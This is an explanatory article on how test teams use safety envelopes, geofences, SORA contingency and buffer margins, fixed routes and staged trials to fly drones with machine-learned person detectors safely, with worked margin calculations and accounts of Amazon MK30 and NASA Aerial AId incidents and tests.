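# Safety envelopes and human takeover in test flights of uncrewed aircraft with machine-learned perception

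## How a test flight with learned perception is set up

An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, flies without a pilot on board. A remote pilot on the ground is responsible for the flight, while conventional flight-control software usually steers the aircraft along a route that the crew programmed before take-off. This software uses the aircraft's position but no information about what lies ahead or below, so it cannot by itself keep clear of someone who walks into the landing area. Developers therefore add a perception system, made up of sensors and software that turn camera, radar or lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) into statements about the surroundings, such as "person, 12 metres ahead". In many of these systems, part of the software is machine-learned, which means that engineers train a neural network on labelled examples instead of writing the rules by hand.

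Developers of learned perception need flights to collect data and find errors, so the aircraft flies before anyone can show that its perception is reliable. Test teams therefore add safeguards that do not depend on the perception system, including limits on where the aircraft may go and a pilot who can take control. Whether those safeguards make a flight near people acceptable depends heavily on what the perception system is connected to.

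### From the sensors to the crew

*Evidence-Based Landing Site Selection and Vison-Based Landing for UAVs in Unstructured Environments* (Sajjadi, Panerati and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-rotor drone, built at the National Research Council Canada, that searches for a place to land. Its parts form the usual chain from sensor to flight commands. A downward-facing depth camera measures the distance to each point in view. An onboard computer divides the image into candidate regions and scores each for flatness, slope and nearby obstacles. The software then picks the most promising region in which a circle of 0.55 metres radius fits, and computes velocity commands that bring the drone over it and down. This drone's perception uses geometry rather than learning, but a learned person detector would occupy the same place in the chain.

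In general, the sensors send data to the perception system, which passes its results to a planner that chooses a destination or path. The planner sends commands to the autopilot, the conventional software that stabilises the aircraft, follows a route and sets the speed of the motors. Perception and autopilot often run on separate computers. The test aircraft in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (2025) carried a small Jetson Nano computer for its landing software and a separate flight controller. This separation means the autopilot can keep the aircraft level if the perception computer crashes. It does not protect against perception errors, because the autopilot has no information of its own about people on the ground and will fly to whatever destination the planner supplies.

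A radio connection called the command link carries commands to the aircraft and sends its status to the ground station, where the crew has its displays and controls. Test crews are larger than ordinary drone crews. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes a Canadian aircraft that can fly with or without someone on board. Remote pilots and flight test engineers monitored its condition live from the ground station, and the remote pilot could take manual control. On other flights, a safety pilot sat on board to watch the automation and take control when needed, and could disengage the autopilot.

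The crew's commands pass through the same autopilot and motors as the planner's, so a takeover can correct a bad decision by the perception system only if the autopilot and motors still work. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a developmental test in which engineers noticed data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds. The team decided to end the flight, and the pilot commanded an automatic landing. The aircraft began to respond, but then its motors went to idle and it dropped.

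The European Union's drone regulation (2025) reserves the term "autonomous operation" for flights in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. A test flight with a pilot ready to take over is therefore not autonomous under this definition, no matter how much of the steering the software does.

### Recording, advising and steering

When Amazon's MK30 delivery drone meets unexpected weather, an obstacle or certain failures, it switches to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to scan for clear ground to land on, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. Suppose a drone like this is on a test flight over a lawn where someone is lying in the grass, and its perception system reports the lawn as clear.

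If the test only records the detector's output, the drone continues along its programmed route and lands on its prepared pad, so a missed detection puts nobody in danger during that flight. *Can Urban Air Mobility Become Reality?* (Pak, Asmer and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of this kind that the German Aerospace Center flew to gather training and validation data for a detector meant to keep landing areas clear of people. NASA did the same in its Aerial AId project on drones for medical emergencies. The *Aerial AId Closeout Report* (Slagel, Lehman and colleagues, 2025) lists 30 filming flights in March 2024, 16 over a crash-test dummy and 14 with human participants.

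A missed detection can still do harm later, because the people one network misses can be left out of the examples used to train the next. NASA's team used an existing detector to pick out the frames that contained people, and the detector overlooked several of them. Only frames in which it had found someone went into the first round of labelling, which biased the dataset.

When perception advises the crew, its output appears on a display. The remote pilot sees the lawn marked as clear and decides whether to land there, so an injury requires both the perception system and the pilot to miss the person. The pilot adds more protection if they have another view of the lawn. A pilot who has only the drone's own video, in which a person may cover a few dozen pixels, is a weaker check than an observer standing beside the lawn.

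Engineers call both of these arrangements open-loop tests because the output does not steer the aircraft. In a closed-loop test, where it does, the planner selects the lawn, the autopilot begins the descent, and the drone comes down on the person unless another safeguard stops it. The time available to stop it depends on height and speed. Sajjadi and colleagues limited their drone's descent to 0.30 metres per second, at which a descent from 10 metres takes 33 seconds. At 2 metres per second, the same descent takes five seconds.

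Amazon tested the MK30's contingency landing in closed loop at Pendleton, Oregon, on 21 February 2025. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025), the team had deliberately placed a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the hovering aircraft to trigger a response. The MK30 detected the drone and descended, struck the cart and came to rest beside it. It then climbed without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, but did not trace that failure to the perception system or any other specific source.

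A good open-loop record may not be enough to justify closing the loop. In a simulation study in *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a network to fly a drone through forests by imitating an expert planner. On recorded expert flights, the network's speed commands were off by only 0.02 to 0.04 metres per second, but when the same network steered the simulated drone, it failed on all 60 missions.

The cause was one of the network's inputs, the last command the drone had received. An expert flies smoothly, so the last command is nearly always a good guess at the next one, and the network had learned to copy it. Lee checked this by swapping inputs between frames. A different last command changed the output by a median of 0.85 metres per second, and a different image changed it by 0.01. The open-loop test hid the problem because each new frame came from the expert's flight. In closed loop, the network's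 small errors added up and nothing corrected them.

Lee's network issued steering commands and did not look for people, so the 60 failures don't show how often a person detector would fail. But the mechanism behind them applies to any perception system that steers the aircraft, because the system's output determines what the camera captures next, including views from heights and angles that the recorded flights may never have covered.

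### The errors that matter

The most dangerous error for a drone about to land is failing to detect a person. Slagel and colleagues found that a widely used detector often missed people filmed from the air. Its training images were mostly taken from ground level, where people are upright and fill much of the frame, but from 50 to 400 feet up they look small and are seen from above.

The same detector also made false detections, labelling the metal roof of a barn as a "bench" and reporting a "giraffe" elsewhere. In *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025), a test of landing decisions by a model that handles both images and text, the model identified a roof as the best available site and then rejected it because of wildlife that was not there. Such an error can be harmful even though the drone stays in the air, because a drone looking for an emergency landing spot may be short of battery, and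 each good site it rejects leaves it with fewer options.

A perception system can also detect an object correctly but misjudge its position. If a drone hovers at 30 metres and the software has the angle of its downward camera wrong by 5 degrees, a person directly below appears about 2.6 metres from their true position, enough to make an occupied landing spot look free. Errors in height can be worse. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that two MK30s on test at Pendleton in December 2024 cut power to their propellers at 217 and 183 feet because faulty lidar readings had led the software to register a landing. It attributes the readings to a software update that made the sensors more sensitive to rain, although FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. Neither account attributes the readings to a learned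 component, but the crashes show how a single wrong distance can bring an aircraft down when the software acts on it without a cross-check.

The last kind of error appears only over time. On a straight pass over a staged camping accident, NASA's detector switched several times between "person" and "kite", which Slagel and colleagues call classification thrashing. A planner that reacted to every frame would repeatedly start and abandon its descent, or commit to landing while the person was missing from the output. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) lists flipping labels and disappearing objects among the signs that a runtime monitor, which checks the perception system during flight, can look for.

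Accumulating evidence over many frames suppresses flicker. Sajjadi and colleagues give each region a running probability of being safe, which starts at 0.5 and has to reach 0.75. Their formula assumes a 95 per cent chance that a region's true state stays the same from one frame to the next. With these settings, one frame with evidence two to one against a region at 0.95 lowers it only to 0.83, so it remains acceptable. However, the formula reinforces repeated errors because it treats each frame as fresh evidence. If the detector misses a person on a lawn in every frame, the lawn's probability of being safe keeps rising. A region starting at 0.5 passes the threshold on the second frame if both frames favour "safe" by two to one, and the drone makes ten updates a second.

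### Confident and wrong

Most detectors attach a score to each output, but a score of 98% for "person" does not mean that such outputs are right 98 times in 100. A typical classifier computes a raw score for each label on its list, raises the number e to the power of each score, and divides each result by the total so that they add up to one. Raw scores of 6 for "bench", 2 for "car" and 1 for "person" give "bench" 98%. That percentage shows how far the score for "bench" is ahead of the others, not how often the network has been right about barn roofs seen from above. If the correct label is missing from the list, the percentages for the listed labels still add up to 100. Some detectors score each label separately, so the scores need not add up to 100%, but those scores also come from training on a limited set of pictures.

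Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, conclude that such scores cannot be used as they are to detect failures. They distinguish several kinds of problematic input: objects of a category that the network never learned, pictures degraded by fog, darkness or a faulty sensor, and familiar objects that look different, such as pedestrians in winter coats for a network trained in summer. Dario and colleagues point out that a network can also fail on pictures that resemble its training data and succeed on some that do not. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) traces part of the problem to the internal features on which the network normally bases its answer. These can be absent even when an image looks valid and yields a high confidence score. A high score on the display is therefore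 not a good reason for a remote pilot to stop watching the ground.

### Who can get hurt

The crew is closest to the aircraft, especially at take-off and landing. European rules divide other people on the ground into involved and uninvolved. People are uninvolved if they do not take part in the operation or do not know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. According to *Who is an 'uninvolved person'?* (2020), from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), people count as involved only if they have given explicit individual consent, have received instructions for an emergency, and are not doing anything else that would stop them from watching the drone and getting out of its way. A notice printed on an event ticket is not enough. People in a park are uninvolved, and so is the driver of a car under the flight path, because a low drone could distract the driver and cause an accident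 without touching the car.

These criteria are hard to apply to tests of person detection. NASA's participants sat, stood and lay face down to imitate casualties, and someone lying face down cannot watch a drone and dodge it. NASA works under American rules and kept no-fly zones around its participants, but a European team would have to ask whether a volunteer in that pose still counts as involved. The answer affects how authorities measure risk, because the method in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets its safety targets for people and aircraft outside the operation. It counts fatal injuries on the ground and in the air, including those of people in other aircraft. Involved persons accept the risk by informed consent, and the operator has to reduce it by appropriate procedures.

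Most of the evidence on injury concerns small drones. In *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Campolettano, Bland and colleagues (2017) struck an instrumented crash-test dummy with three drone models weighing between 1.2 and 11 kilograms. The estimated risk of serious injury was at most 11.6 per cent when the drones flew into the dummy, but several impacts gave a risk above 50 per cent when they fell on it, and risk rose with weight. The MK30 weighs up to 37 kilograms (82 pounds), more than three times as much as the heaviest drone tested. According to *Experimental Investigation and Safety Classification Evaluation of Small Drone Collision with Humans*, falling drones threaten the head and neck most. This matters for any safeguard that stops the motors, because doing so can make the aircraft fall.

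Propellers cause a different pattern of injury. *Recreational Drone-Related Injuries in Children* cites a study of all age groups in which 49 per cent of the injured had cuts to the hand or fingers. It also cites case reports of a fractured skull and a ruptured eye from direct impacts. Fire is another hazard. FLYING reports that two MK30s hit a crane in October 2025 and both had battery fires.

### The safeguards in order

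Before take-off, the crew sets a safety envelope, which limits the aircraft's location, height, speed, operating conditions and distance from people. The envelope includes the operational volume, the airspace that the aircraft must not leave. Around this volume is the ground risk buffer, a strip of ground where an aircraft that has left the volume should come down. The aircraft flies a waypoint mission, following positions and heights that the crew chose in advance. During the flight, a runtime monitor, if the aircraft has one, checks whether the perception output is fit to use, and the crew at the ground station watches for departures from the test plan. If the aircraft departs from the plan, the remote pilot or safety pilot takes over by steering directly or by commanding a prepared action such as hold, return or land. If the command link fails, the autopilot carries out a preprogrammed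 response, often a return to the launch point. If the other measures fail to keep the aircraft within its limits, a flight termination system ends the flight, for example by cutting the motors and opening a parachute.

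## The safety envelope: where the aircraft may be and how much margin it needs

The safety envelope, which the team writes down before the flight, limits where, how high, how fast and how near to people the aircraft may fly during a test. EASA also expects an operator's first outline of an operation to specify the aircraft type, whether the remote pilot will keep the aircraft in sight, and environmental limits such as time of day and weather. If the flight breaches any of these limits, the crew stops the test, even if the aircraft and its software are working correctly.

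### Flight envelope, geofence and ODD

The safety envelope is different from the flight envelope, which EASA describes as covering the aircraft's safe performance limits, such as minimum and maximum speed and structural strength. The flight envelope comes from the aircraft's design and stays the same at every site, whereas a team writes a new safety envelope for each test. A multirotor that descends straight down too fast can sink into its own downwash and lose lift, which puts it outside its flight envelope even over an empty test field. If the same drone cruises steadily over a school next to the field, it is within its flight envelope but outside the safety envelope.

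A geofence is a boundary that software enforces. It can keep the aircraft within the envelope's limits on location and height, but it cannot keep a minimum distance from people, because the software only compares the aircraft's position with a stored boundary. If a dog walker enters the field, the flight may be outside its safety envelope even though the aircraft has not moved and the geofence has not triggered.

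The perception system also has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. For a person detector, these might include a range of heights and camera angles and certain kinds of ground and daylight. For example, a drone might be hovering at 30 metres late on a clear afternoon with little wind. Its detector was trained only on images from midday or overcast flights. The sun is 8 degrees above the horizon, so people cast shadows seven times their height, and glare covers part of the image whenever the camera tilts west. The drone is inside its flight envelope and geofence, but its detector is outside its ODD, and the way the drone flies doesn't reveal this.

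Ordinary operating limits may not exclude such a flight. Under EU rules, night begins when the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon, so a daytime-only limit still allows flying throughout sunset. EASA also expects crews to check the weather before and during the operation, using sources such as aerodrome reports, but those reports cover wind, visibility and cloud, not the angle of the sun. If the team wants to limit sun angle, it has to write that limit into the safety envelope.

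In a closed-loop test, the aircraft should stay within the detector's operational design domain (ODD). In an open-loop test, the team may deliberately fly outside it, for example in low sun, to record images missing from the detector's dataset. This adds no danger because the aircraft still follows its programmed route. Testers can leave the ODD for good reasons like this, provided that the safety envelope does not rely on the detector.

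### The volumes around a flight

In Europe, operators who need individual approval usually set limits on where the aircraft may fly using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS (2024), an international group of aviation authorities, wrote version 2.5, and EASA published its own adaptation on 29 September 2025. The adaptation took effect immediately, but Finland was still accepting applications under version 2.0 in January 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology* (2026).

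SORA starts from the flight geography, the space in which the aircraft flies during normal operation. A team can draw it as a corridor along each planned route, as a larger block for many similar flights, or as a set of separate volumes. It has to include any point where the aircraft is to hover or circle. A corridor suits an open-loop test on a programmed route. In a closed-loop landing test, the planner picks the landing site, so the team has to draw the flight geography around every site the planner might pick.

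The contingency volume surrounds the flight geography and gives the crew room to recover from a deviation. Together they make up the operational volume, and the ground risk buffer surrounds the footprint of that volume.

There may be people in the buffer, so the operator rates the risk on the ground using the highest population density found anywhere under the operational volume or in the buffer. To keep uninvolved people out of both, a team has to make the whole footprint what EU rules call a controlled ground area, where the operator can ensure that only involved persons are present. That might mean closing a footpath or posting staff at the gates.

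The adjacent ground area lies beyond the buffer, where the aircraft might crash if it flies away and nobody can regain control. It extends from the operational volume as far as the aircraft could fly in three minutes at its maximum speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For a drone with a maximum speed of 30 m/s, that distance is 5.4 kilometres. EASA treats the direction and duration of such a flight as random, so the operator uses the average population density here instead of the highest, and separately checks for large outdoor gatherings within 1 kilometre of the operational volume. EASA also tells operators not to extend the operational volume into areas they don't intend to use just to change which ground counts as adjacent.

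### Normal, abnormal and loss of control

SORA also sets out procedures for each state of the operation. In normal operation, the crew follows standard procedures. If the crew can no longer continue with these but nobody is in immediate danger, the situation is abnormal, and the crew uses a contingency procedure to bring the flight back to normal or end it safely. EASA's *Specific operation risk assessment* (2023), a set of slides on the draft of version 2.5, gives returning home, manual control and landing at a prepared site as examples. Manual takeover is therefore a contingency procedure, and the contingency volume has to be large enough for it.

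Entering the contingency volume always makes the situation abnormal, but an abnormal situation can also begin well inside the flight geography. For example, if the perception computer freezes during a closed-loop test while the drone hovers over the middle of the field, the crew can no longer run the test as planned, even though the drone is where it should be.

Loss of control begins when no contingency procedure can handle the situation, or when the outcome, in EASA's words, "highly relies on providence". It includes leaving the operational volume, or crashing inside it after the aircraft leaves its route and the remote pilot cannot control it. An unplanned flight termination also counts, even if the parachute opens correctly over empty ground.

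The crew responds to loss of control with emergency procedures, such as landing immediately or activating the flight termination system. EASA expects these to start as soon as the aircraft reaches the boundary of the operational volume. The crew may start them earlier if it recognises an unrecoverable failure, such as a loss of propulsion. A separate emergency response plan covers the aftermath, such as calling the emergency services, but not control of the aircraft.

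These states describe a drone that strays better than they describe a perception error. EASA considers an operation in control when the crew can manage the situation so that nobody on the ground or aboard another aircraft is in immediate danger. When a drone descends towards the person its detector missed on the lawn, that person is in immediate danger and the crew does not know it, so the operation is probably already out of control by this definition. Yet the drone is in the middle of its flight geography, at its planned speed, and every display shows a normal flight.

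A larger contingency volume or a wider buffer would not help that person, because these margins protect people outside the flight geography from an aircraft that leaves it. To protect people underneath it, the team has to keep them away, limit how close the aircraft may come, or have someone who can notice the error in time.

### How wide the contingency volume has to be

For a multirotor that responds to a deviation by stopping, the contingency volume has to be wide enough to cover errors in the aircraft's position, the distance it flies before anyone reacts, and the distance it needs to stop:

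margin = position error + v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. Suppose a drone flies at 10 m/s, the pilot reacts after 1 second, the drone brakes at 5 m/s², and position errors total 6 metres. The drone covers 10 metres before the pilot reacts and another 10 while braking, so with the position errors the margin is 26 metres.

Annex A of SORA adds up the same parts. It gives a multirotor's stopping distance as v² / (2 g tan θ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s², and θ is the drone's tilt angle. This is the same formula, because a multirotor brakes by tilting backwards and a tilt of θ gives a deceleration of g tan θ. Braking at 5 m/s² corresponds to a tilt of 27 degrees. EASA's example assumes 45 degrees, which shortens the stopping distance to 5.1 metres. Its default position errors total 7 metres: 3 for satellite navigation,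 3 for how well the drone holds its position and 1 for the map. Adding the stopping distance, these errors and the distance flown during a 1-second reaction time gives 22.1 metres.

If the pilot needs 5 seconds to take over, the drone flies 50 metres before it begins to brake, and the margin grows from 26 to 66 metres. The table compares this increase with the effect of changing the drone's speed, for the same deceleration and position error.

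| Speed | Reaction time | Distance before reaction | Braking distance | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1 s | 10 m | 10 m | 6 m | 26 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 s | 50 m | 10 m | 6 m | 66 m |
| 20 m/s | 1 s | 20 m | 40 m | 6 m | 66 m |
| 3.7 m/s | 5 s | 18.5 m | 1.4 m | 6 m | 26 m |

Doubling the speed therefore requires as much extra space as adding four seconds of reaction time. A team that expects slow takeovers can also keep the original 26 metres by slowing the drone to 3.7 m/s.

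EASA assumes 1 second for a manual reaction by default and lets operators substitute real values if they have evidence for them. The default may be too short for test flights, because the reaction time starts when the drone crosses the edge of the flight geography. If the crew takes three seconds to notice the crossing, that time counts, as does any delay in the command link.

The braking figure also needs checking against the actual aircraft. If the autopilot limits tilt to 20 degrees, the drone can brake at only about 3.6 m/s², and the stopping distance rises from 10 to 14 metres. EASA's formula applies to drones that can produce thrust of at least twice their weight, and it leaves out the time the drone takes to tilt. It also has no term for wind. If 10 m/s is the drone's speed through the air, a tailwind of 5 m/s carries it over the ground at 15 m/s, and the margin becomes 43.5 metres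 even if the drone brakes just as hard. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so it has to turn round. In EASA's example, an aircraft flying at 30 m/s and banking at 30 degrees needs a contingency volume 196 metres wide.

Two details in EASA's documents can mislead a team that copies numbers without redoing the calculation. EASA's 2023 slides allow for position errors in the flight geography, and only for reaction and manoeuvre in the contingency volume, whereas the 2025 text adds the errors to the contingency volume. Both methods put the outer boundary in the same place, but a team that mixes them could leave the errors out altogether. The 2025 text also contains a sample operations manual entry with a horizontal contingency margin of 34.5 metres. The formula gives 19.6 metres for the inputs listed beside it, so the printed figure is on the safe side in this case.

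### From height to ground risk buffer

The contingency volume needs a margin at the top as well. For a multirotor at 10 m/s, Annex A allows 1 metre for error in a barometric altimeter, 7 metres for the climb during a 1-second reaction and 5.1 metres for the drone to lose its speed. If the top of the contingency volume is 70 metres above the ground, normal flight can therefore reach about 57 metres.

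The simplest way to size the ground risk buffer is the one-to-one rule, which makes the buffer as wide as the operational volume is high, so a volume 70 metres high needs a 70-metre buffer. Annex A adds half the width of the aircraft, which is 0.5 metres for a drone measuring 1 metre between its outermost blade tips. Without that half metre, the outer edge of the buffer in this example is 96 metres from the area of normal flight.

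The 5-second takeover increases this distance in two ways, because a drone leaving through the top also has longer to climb. The vertical margin grows from 13 to 41 metres. If the team still wants to fly at 57 metres, the contingency volume has to be 98 metres high, the buffer widens to 98 metres, and the total distance from the area of normal flight becomes 164 metres. If the ceiling has to stay at 70 metres, normal flight can go no higher than 29 metres.

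The one-to-one rule assumes that a falling aircraft moves sideways no further than it drops. Annex A gives a more detailed calculation for rotorcraft and multirotors, in which the aircraft keeps its forward speed while it falls. A drone that loses power at 10 m/s and a height of 70 metres takes 3.8 seconds to reach the ground and travels 38 metres, well within the 70-metre buffer. Above about 18.5 m/s, it would travel more than 70 metres, so the one-to-one rule is less cautious for low, fast flights than it looks. Air resistance would shorten the real distance, and a tailwind could lengthen it.

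The size of the buffer can depend more on how the flight ends than on the height. Suppose a parachute takes 1 second to open and then lowers the drone at 4 m/s in a wind of 8 m/s. From 70 metres, the drone drifts far enough to need a buffer of 150 metres. The parachute softens the impact but spreads the possible landing points over more ground. The difference is larger for fixed-wing aircraft. In EASA's example, an aircraft that glides 20 metres for every metre it drops would need a buffer of almost 3 kilometres if the crew only switched off its motor at a height of about 150 metres. If the control surfaces also moved to a position that prevents gliding, the buffer would shrink to 151 metres.

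British rules also base the buffer on the particular aircraft. The CAA's *operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*, a guidance page from the national aviation authority, requires applicants to show how they calculated the buffer and to account for the drone's flight characteristics and containment requirements. All of these calculations assume that the flight ends at the boundary. A drone whose motors keep running can fly across the buffer, so SORA sets separate requirements for containment.

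### Fitting the volumes onto a site

EASA describes two ways to lay out a flight area. The operator can draw the flight geography it wants and add the margins around it, or start with the land it controls and subtract the margins to find where it can fly. The second method suits a test team that wants to keep uninvolved people out of the whole footprint.

If the team can close a square field, 300 metres on each side, to the public, the 1-second reaction requires a margin of 96 metres on every side. This leaves a 108-metre square for normal flight, about 13 per cent of the field. With the 5-second reaction and the ceiling held at 70 metres, the margin grows to 136 metres and leaves a 28-metre square. If the team instead keeps its flying height of 57 metres, the margin grows to 164 metres and leaves no room for normal flight.

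Places inside the flight geography can need margins too. If an occupied house is in the middle of the site, EASA advises the operator to surround it with its own contingency volume and ground risk buffer. In the example with the faster reaction, these margins would keep normal flight at least 96 metres from the house.

A person detector has to work at close range, but these margins keep the drone far from everyone outside the test. The team can shrink the margins by lowering the ceiling, slowing the drone or shortening the reaction time, or it can use only involved persons as subjects. Flying lower and slower also changes the camera's images, so a test with small margins may not cover the heights and speeds at which the drone will later operate.

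### How a geofence works and what defeats it

Before the flight, the crew loads a boundary and a height limit into the autopilot. During the flight, the autopilot repeatedly compares its estimate of the aircraft's position with these limits. If the estimate falls outside them, the autopilot takes an action the crew chose in advance, such as a warning, hold, return, landing or termination. SORA's glossary calls a function that helps keep an aircraft inside a volume "geo-caging" and one that keeps it out of a volume "geo-fencing", though in everyday use "geofence" covers both. A test site with a house in the middle needs both functions.

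SORA's volumes suggest two boundaries with different actions. At the edge of the flight geography, the autopilot can carry out a contingency procedure by commanding the drone to stop or return. At the edge of the operational volume, an emergency procedure should begin.

The automatic response also saves space. If the autopilot reacts in 0.2 seconds, the drone in the example travels 2 metres before braking instead of 10, and the contingency margin falls from 26 to 18 metres. This is why EASA accepts shorter reaction times for automatic systems.

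When perception is unproven, the greater benefit of the geofence is that it works regardless of why the aircraft is heading for the boundary. If a false detection makes the planner choose a landing spot on the road beyond the field, the autopilot can stop the drone at the boundary without checking whether the detection was correct. This protection depends on the accuracy of the position estimate, the aircraft's ability to carry out the command, and the reliability of the computer that runs the check.

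If interference shifts the position estimate by 40 metres, the drone may already be 40 metres beyond the line when the geofence triggers. The 6 metres in the margin cover only ordinary errors. A return command may not help, because the autopilot navigates home using the same faulty position. EASA warns that satellite-based height may be unreliable near or between large buildings. Its containment requirements also cover failures in external systems that support the flight, such as satellite navigation.

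Errors in the boundary itself have a similar effect. If someone loads the boundary from last week's site or swaps two coordinates, the autopilot will enforce the wrong line. Height limits can also be misleading on sloping ground. If the autopilot measures height from the take-off point and the crew launches from a hill, the drone may be 20 metres higher above the valley than the display shows. A one-to-one buffer based on the displayed height would then be 20 metres too narrow.

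**Wind.** A geofence can command a drone to turn back, but the drone cannot return against wind faster than its top airspeed. A drone with a top airspeed of 15 m/s in an 18 m/s wind drifts downwind at 3 m/s even at full power, and crosses a 26-metre margin in under nine seconds. The crew may not expect this, because they measure wind at ground level, where it is often weaker. The wind limit in the safety envelope must therefore apply at the height of the flight and leave the drone enough spare speed to return.

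If the perception software and the geofence run on the same computer, a fault in the perception software can overload or crash the computer and delay or stop the boundary check. Such faults are especially likely in a test because the perception software is new and changes often. Running the geofence on a separate flight controller, as in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline*, removes this problem.

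Separate computers do not make the geofence independent of the perception system if the flight controller takes its position from that system. Some drones estimate their movement from camera images where satellite signals are weak. An error in that estimate can steer the drone off course and also make the geofence wrongly place it inside the boundary. EASA asks designers to examine claims of independence and separation when they assess containment. For a test team, this means tracing every input to the boundary check, including its position data and power supply, and identifying which of them would fail together with the software under test.

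## Planned routes and the gradual approach to flying near people

On a waypoint mission, the autopilot follows programmed positions without using the perception system's output, so a perception error cannot affect the route. A geofence, by contrast, stops the aircraft after an error has sent it the wrong way.

### Why a fixed route is a safeguard

A waypoint mission is a list of points, each with a latitude, a longitude and a height, and often a speed or an action such as hovering for ten seconds. The autopilot compares the aircraft's estimated position with the line to the next waypoint, corrects any deviation, and moves on to the next entry when the aircraft comes close enough.

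Because the list exists before the flight, the team can check each leg on a map for who might be underneath, how close the route comes to a participant, and which way the aircraft would be moving if its motors stopped. The team cannot do this for a route that a planner will choose in the air.

The protection lasts only as long as the perception computer cannot change the list or switch the autopilot to another mode. Developers who plan to close the loop later often connect the two computers from the start and rely on a software setting to block the commands, but someone can leave that setting wrong. Unplugging the connection is safer. On flights that need the computers connected at some times and disconnected at others, a relay that the pilot can open by radio gives similar protection.

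A fixed route also has a drawback, because the aircraft does not respond to its perception system's correct detections any more than to its errors. If the detector reports a crane ahead during an open-loop test, the aircraft will still fly into it unless the crew intervenes. The team therefore needs current information from other sources about obstacles along the route.

### The crane at Tolleson

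On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same crane nine minutes apart in Tolleson, Arizona. They were on commercial flights, not tests, but they were following planned routes at about 200 feet, and Amazon relied on ground staff to look for new obstacles. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent search site for the agency's records, reproduces the investigators' account of the first collision. Staff scanned the area from a rooftop each morning and again around midday. At about 06:58 that day, they found nothing in the way. Between 07:30 and 08:00, a crew put up a mobile crane 1.25 miles from the launch site and later extended it to about 197 feet. The first drone struck it at 09:49.

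Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the crane went up after the scan, so the scan could not have detected it. With scans at seven and at midday, an obstacle can stand for up to about five hours before the next scan, and this crane took half an hour to erect. A higher route would have cleared the crane at its height that morning, but the same model can reach about 300 feet.

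The second collision would have been easier to prevent. The first drone's flight data end at 09:49:03. According to *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025), the second drone left the delivery site more than seven minutes later, at 09:56:25. By then the crane operator had stopped work to look for damage, so the drone hit a stationary crane. A rule that grounds every aircraft on a route as soon as one goes missing would have kept the second drone on the ground, if the crew had noticed the loss within those seven minutes.

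DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) suggests that either a failure of the drones' autonomous systems or a gap in the planning may have caused the crash. In an open-loop test, only the planning can prevent such a collision. Planning is easier for a test team than for a delivery company, because the team flies a few routes over ground it controls, and someone can inspect the whole route just before each take-off.

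### Changing one thing at a time

Test teams usually bring aircraft with learned perception closer to people in stages. Each new stage can change what the perception output controls or who is near the aircraft. If a team changes both at once, it takes on two untested risks and will find it harder to tell why a flight went wrong. The table sets out a cautious order for the stages.

| Stage | What a missed person leads to | What should justify starting |
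|---|---|---|
| Simulation and recorded data | A wrong entry in a log | A clear list of what to measure |
| Open-loop flight | A wrong entry in a log | A checked route, and proof that the perception computer cannot command the autopilot |
| Closed-loop flight over empty ground | A landing in the wrong place | Logged commands that would have been right on real flights, and a takeover that works |
| Closed-loop flight near dummies | A damaged dummy | Few takeovers, with a known cause for each |
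| Closed-loop flight near briefed participants | Injury to someone who accepted the risk | Distances and takeover times that protect people even if the detector misses them |
| Closed-loop flight near bystanders | Injury to someone who did not accept the risk | A low failure rate in everyday conditions, and the authority's approval |

The justification for flying near participants does not depend on the detector's record, because a run of successful trials is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If the detector misses someone on a fraction p of approaches, the chance of n approaches in a row without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a p of roughly 3/n. After 30 approaches without a miss, a miss rate of nearly 10 per cent is therefore still plausible, and the team would need about 3,000 such approaches to reduce the highest plausible rate to one in a thousand.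 These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble later flights, so 30 passes over one dummy in the same shirt are much weaker evidence.

A software change can also invalidate earlier evidence. DroneXL reports that Amazon halted deliveries in Arizona and Texas in January 2025 after the December 2024 test crashes, which followed a software update. A test team should go back to an earlier stage after a change that could affect how the aircraft flies or what it detects.

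### Aerial AId: a dummy first, then people

NASA's Aerial AId flights of March 2024 brought people closer to the aircraft, but the team ran its detector only afterwards, on the recorded video. The flights also did not use the monitoring software that the project built for the detector. The team filmed with a Skydio 2, a small commercial drone, at a test range at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia. Slagel and colleagues report 30 flights on five days, with a total of 480 minutes in the air.

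At first, NASA did not authorise human participants because of the hazards of collecting the data. The team therefore made its first 16 flights, on 4, 7 and 12 March, over a 150-pound crash-test dummy representing a man 5 feet 8 inches tall. The team varied the dummy's appearance with changes of clothing and a wig, but it could not move by itself or hold a standing pose. After NASA approved human participants, four people took part in the last 14 flights, on 21 and 22 March. On 12 of those flights, the team filmed staged emergencies in which a participant and the dummy lay or sat beside two crashed bicycles or among wrecked camping equipment.

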